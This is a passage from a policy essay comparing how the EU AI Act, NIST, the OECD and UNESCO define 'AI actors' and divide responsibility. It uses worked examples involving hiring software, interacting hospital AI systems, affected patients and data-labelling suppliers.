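Fixed roles are also hard to apply when people keep changing a system. Schnurr (2026) gives a hypothetical example in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. A retailer buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. It then feeds the software attendance and performance data to assess staff for promotion, and adds a feature that analyses videos from candidates. Unless the vendor's original assessment anticipated these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider.

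Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the software on the past year's applications, or use the vendor's own settings to lower the score needed for the shortlist. Either could shift the results for some groups of applicants. Whether the change makes the retailer a provider depends partly on what the vendor covered in its first assessment, so a vendor can spare its customers from becoming providers by defining the system's purpose broadly. Company A's position is similarly unclear. If X had assessed its system only for monitoring productivity, A's use of it for dismissals would be a new purpose, but one within the same entry on the Act's list. Schnurr says companies need guidance on changes within a single entry.

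General-purpose AI makes the boundary even less clear. A company that builds a recruiting tool on a chatbot to filter applicants automatically clearly becomes a provider. It is less clear whether a company becomes one if it gives all its staff the chatbot and someone in human resources uses it to summarise and compare CVs. An AI agent might also start doing high-risk work that nobody assigned to it, and Schnurr considers the rule on changes of purpose ill-suited to that case.

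His most troubling example is a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. The first scores a patient's surgical risk. That score affects the second system's advice on anaesthetic and the threshold at which the third warns that a patient on the ward is deteriorating. The fourth helps allocate beds, based partly on the third system's output. The first system's vendor then issues a planned update that makes its scores more accurate for elderly patients. The update probably isn't a substantial modification, but the second and third systems now receive scores that differ from those their vendors tested them on. The warnings may get worse, even though every vendor could have done its job properly. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on modifications and on responsibilities along the value chain.

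These examples weaken the claim that named roles solve the problem, but named roles still have an advantage over the broad term. When a retailer and a vendor dispute which of them is the provider, the Act gives them a test, and a regulator or court can eventually apply it. Two AI actors who disagree about their roles have no equivalent. The OECD's rule against shifting responsibility to others is useful against a company that blames its supplier for its own failings, but less useful to the four vendors, who first need to know who is responsible for the faulty warnings.

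### Incidents and unfinished work at NIST

The division of responsibility matters most after something goes wrong, when someone may have to shut a system down within hours. On 14 May 2026 NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents, from attacks on AI systems to harm caused by malfunction or misuse. It included an hour-long panel on "Roles and Responsibilities in the era of AI Agents", with speakers from organisations including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

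NIST published its report on the workshop, Internal Report 8621, in November. The workshop had more than 400 participants. NIST's bulletin on the report lists "clarifying coordination and responsibilities across model developers, deployers, and users" among the areas for future work, along with updating NIST's guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents. The division of work in an emergency, then, still needed clarifying almost four years after NIST published the AI RMF.

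That is weaker evidence against the term "AI actors" than it may seem. The workshop covered incidents, not the whole AI lifecycle, and the report reflects what participants told NIST. They could have found the same gap if NIST had used narrower labels, since the bulletin also describes responsibilities as unclear for the narrower list of "developers, deployers, and users".

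## Who should count as an AI actor

The bodies that use the term "AI actors" disagree about three groups: people a system affects, people who use it, and companies that supply its data, computing power and money. The OECD and NIST differ on all three, and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, has a third definition. Its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a voluntary text that member states adopted in November 2021, defines an AI actor as "any actor involved in at least one stage of the AI system life ...". UNESCO's life cycle is longer than the OECD's because it includes use, trade and financing.

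| Is this an AI actor? | OECD | NIST | UNESCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| An affected person who never uses the system | No, a stakeholder | Yes | Not unless she takes part in some stage |
| Someone who uses AI at home | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| A supplier of data | Yes under the Principles, but the 2026 guidance groups it apart | Yes | Probably, as part of development |
| A supplier of computing power | Probably not | Not named | Not named |
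| A funder | Probably not | Yes | Yes |

### People whom a system affects

Affected people often know things that a system's makers do not. A patients' association might be the first to notice that the lung-cancer software misses tumours in people with scarred lungs, because its members compare their experiences. This is the best reason for NIST's approach, which gives such people a recognised part in reporting effects and setting limits. While NIST was still drafting, EPIC (2022), an American privacy group, praised it for involving a broader range of stakeholders. AVID, a project that catalogues failures in AI systems, wanted NIST to write for affected communities as well as about them, so that they could manage their own risks.

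Who counts as an AI actor also affects what NIST asks of organisations. One outcome in its Core, Govern 5, is "robust engagement with relevant AI actors". Under the OECD's narrower definition, a hospital could achieve this outcome by talking only to other companies.

The American Civil Liberties Union's *Call for Comments AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) acknowledged that NIST's draft counted affected people as AI actors but objected to giving them only a "consultative" role. The ACLU wanted them to be key decision-makers, able to refuse an algorithmic evaluation without penalty, correct wrong information, and contest either a decision or any use of the system. NIST's final text no longer describes their role as consultative, but they still only "inform" the people who build and run systems.

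However, calling the patient an actor also brings her under the "collective responsibility" that NIST expects of AI actors, even though she has no control over the lung-cancer software. A careless hospital could then complain that patients had failed to report the software's faults. The OECD avoids this problem by holding only those with an active role accountable, but as a result, affected people appear in its Principles mainly as recipients of information.

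To compare the texts, suppose the software gives the patient a low score, the hospital sends her home, and a later scan finds a tumour.

| What she might want | NIST's Core | OECD Principles | OECD's 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explanation | The organisation explains and documents the model, though not necessarily for her | Plain information about the output, "where feasible and useful" | The main factors behind the result, in clear and simple terms |
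| A review | A process for appealing outcomes | Information that lets her challenge the output | Monitoring that includes "appeal and override" |
| A say beforehand | Consultation "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance" | Nothing specific | A chance to comment before major decisions |
| A remedy | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | A remedy from a company that caused or contributed to the harm |

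The OECD Principles don't explicitly require anyone to hear her challenge. NIST fills that gap with Measure 3.3, under which organisations set up ways for "end users and impacted communities" to report problems and appeal. Because NIST names those communities directly, she would have access to the appeal process whether or not NIST called her an AI actor.

In its 2026 guidance, the OECD treats affected people as stakeholders but expects companies to engage with them in good faith, give them complete information in time, and respond to their views. It also suggests letting some of them take part in or review tests. In healthcare, it says, a company that consulted patients' representatives might learn that they value an understandable result over a small gain in accuracy. The OECD accepts that a company with hundreds of AI systems may be able to consult people about individual products only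 in certain high-risk settings.

UNESCO goes furthest on review, recommending that the patient be able to learn the reasons for a decision affecting her rights and put her case to a designated staff member who can correct it. But UNESCO's definition does not make her an AI actor. The specific process protects her, and NIST could call her a stakeholder while keeping all its outcomes on consultation and appeal. The OECD's terms are better on this point because they make clear that she isn't responsible for the software.

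### People who use it

UNESCO names "end-users" among its examples of AI actors, alongside researchers, engineers and businesses. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) already included end-users, and it followed a consultation that produced more than 50,000 comments.

The case for including users is that much of the harm depends on what they do. The lung-cancer software may work as its developer promised, but a doctor who treats a low score as an all-clear can still miss a tumour. General-purpose AI strengthens the argument, since the same model can draft a letter or rank job applicants. ITI, a trade association for technology companies, told NIST in 2022 that the draft framework overstated how much control designers and developers have over such systems. It suggested simplifying the categories to "developer" and "deployer" (whoever decides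 what a system is for and puts it into operation), but NIST kept its longer list. ITI's members include developers who would gain from moving responsibility towards their customers, but ITI is right that a developer cannot choose every use.

Counting users as AI actors is difficult because "user" also covers someone asking a chatbot for a recipe. UNESCO says AI actors should promote social justice, make reasonable efforts to avoid discriminatory outcomes, and reduce the environmental impact of AI systems. It would be strange to expect much of this from someone who wants a recipe. UNESCO ties responsibility to each actor's role, so this person would have almost none, but then there is little point in calling them an AI actor. UNESCO also tells AI actors to inform users when a service relies on AI, as if users were a separate group.

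The OECD's position depends on what it means to "operate" a system, and its wording leaves the cook's status open. Principle 1.5 lists suppliers and users separately from AI actors, which suggests that the term includes neither group. But the "AI knowledge" that suppliers provide includes models and code, and a company that supplies a model has often built it, which makes the company an AI actor. The groups therefore overlap, and a hospital can be both a user of the lung-cancer software and an actor that operates it.

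NIST's *Descriptions of AI Actor Tasks*, in Appendix A, names end users under deployment, but it also counts "users who interpret or incorporate the output of AI systems" among those who operate and monitor the systems, which is a more useful description. A doctor who uses an AI system's score in a diagnosis fits it well, and her use of the system affects someone else, whereas a person who asks a chatbot about her own cough is mainly taking a risk for herself. NIST does not separate the two, since its entry on end users ranges from AI experts to people using technology for the first time.

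The EU AI Act draws roughly this line by excluding personal, non-professional use from its definition of a deployer. The line is practical but imperfect, because a person at home could still use AI to make explicit images of someone for harassment and blackmail, which is one of the OECD's examples of severe harm. Criminal law suits that case better than a framework written for organisations, so the example is not a strong reason to count every home user as an AI actor.

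UNESCO's position makes it hard to count an AI system as an actor. Its definition refers to natural and legal persons, and it asks governments to ensure that they can always attribute responsibility to people or "existing legal entities". UNESCO accepts that people may hand over some decisions for efficiency, but the choice to do so remains theirs. If a hospital let an AI agent book biopsies and the agent cancelled an urgent one, the hospital could not shift responsibility to the agent.

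### Suppliers of data, computing power and money

An endnote in the OECD's 2026 guidance equates "AI actors" with enterprises in the AI lifecycle, which seems to leave out suppliers. The OECD also uses the term this way elsewhere in the document, when it advises suppliers and users to ask what standards "the AI actor" has promised to follow, clearly meaning the company that develops or deploys the system.

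However, the endnote is a poor test of who is not an AI actor. Taken literally, it would also exclude individuals, whom the Principles expressly include. Its opening list of lifecycle phases includes "collect and process data". A company that gathers chest scans and marks the tumours on them does this, but the OECD places data provision and labelling in Group 1, with the suppliers. The company is therefore an AI actor under the Principles and a supplier under the guidance. This overlap is untidy but not contradictory, because the OECD allows a company to belong to more than one group.

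Supplying computing power or money is further from the lifecycle, because the OECD has no phase for either. A cloud company that only rents out servers would probably be one of the "suppliers" in Principle 1.5, though it would become an actor if it also ran the AI system for customers. A company that only rents out servers may still be able to stop a dangerous system by cutting off access, which is a reason to give it a duty to act in such a case but not to count it as an actor. The OECD can give it that duty, as the guidance does, without making it accountable for how well the software reads scans.

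Funders are harder to classify. NIST lists "system funders" among those who carry out AI Design. This makes sense for an investor who insists that the lung-cancer software also produce risk scores for insurers, because that investor has helped to decide what the system is for. A pension fund that holds a few shares in the developer fits the category less well. UNESCO treats financing as a stage of the life cycle, so it appears to include both. NIST's approach is easier to defend if "system funders" means funders who help to shape the system, although NIST does not say so.

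The OECD's skin-cancer example shows why it matters who counts as an AI actor. Company Y, the developer, buys its images from Company B, whose workers suffer from labelling graphic pictures. B offers them no psychological support and has no system for hearing their concerns. The law where B is based gives workers little protection, so voluntary standards matter more than usual.

If B is an AI actor, then under the Principles it should itself respect "internationally recognised labour rights" and manage risks to its workers. If B is only a supplier, those duties fall on Y, which should co-operate with B to address the risks. B could then argue that the Principles contain no specific duties for it. The lifecycle wording gives the better answer, because B employs the workers and could offer them support immediately.

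Under the guidance, B should end and remedy the harm because B causes it, whether or not B is an AI actor. The guidance therefore covers suppliers better than the Principles do, without widening the term.

The workers process data for an AI system, so on a plain reading of the OECD's definition they are AI actors as well as the people harmed. The OECD's guidance describes workers like them as stakeholders, which is consistent, since every AI actor is also a stakeholder. But it would be perverse to hold them responsible for their own working conditions because of their active role. The limits that the OECD places on accountability, especially an actor's role and ability to act, are essential to avoiding that conclusion.

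The patients in the photographs have no such role, even though the software could not exist without them. The ACLU raised a similar problem with NIST's draft, which listed data scientists, engineers and "data providers" under data collection but did not identify the people the data came from. "Data providers" could include the patients, but it more naturally means a company like B. The ACLU proposed practical guidance on informed consent, privacy and possible payment, which would help the patients more than being added to the list.

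Civil society groups have criticised the 2026 guidance mostly for reasons other than where it draws this boundary. OECD Watch, which represents such groups at the OECD, lists the coverage of suppliers, developers and users as one of the document's key features. Its main complaint is that the OECD does not set out the wide range of harms that AI can do to people, workers and the environment. Petterson, in *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, reports a similar objection from the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, which wanted concrete recommendations on risks such as violations of labour rights. The OECD deliberately kept its approach "risk-agnostic" so that the text would not become outdated, though it included a list of high-risk uses and several worked examples.

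One of OECD Watch's criticisms is that the OECD fails to call attention to governments as users of AI, and to repressive ones as possible misusers. The OECD does tell companies to consider whether a customer is a police force or an intelligence agency, but because it wrote the guidance for companies, it treats such a customer as a risk to assess rather than as a party with duties. UNESCO, by contrast, addresses its member states "both as AI actors and as authorities" that make the rules. The OECD's Principles would also cover a police force that ran its own surveillance software, since it would be operating an AI system.
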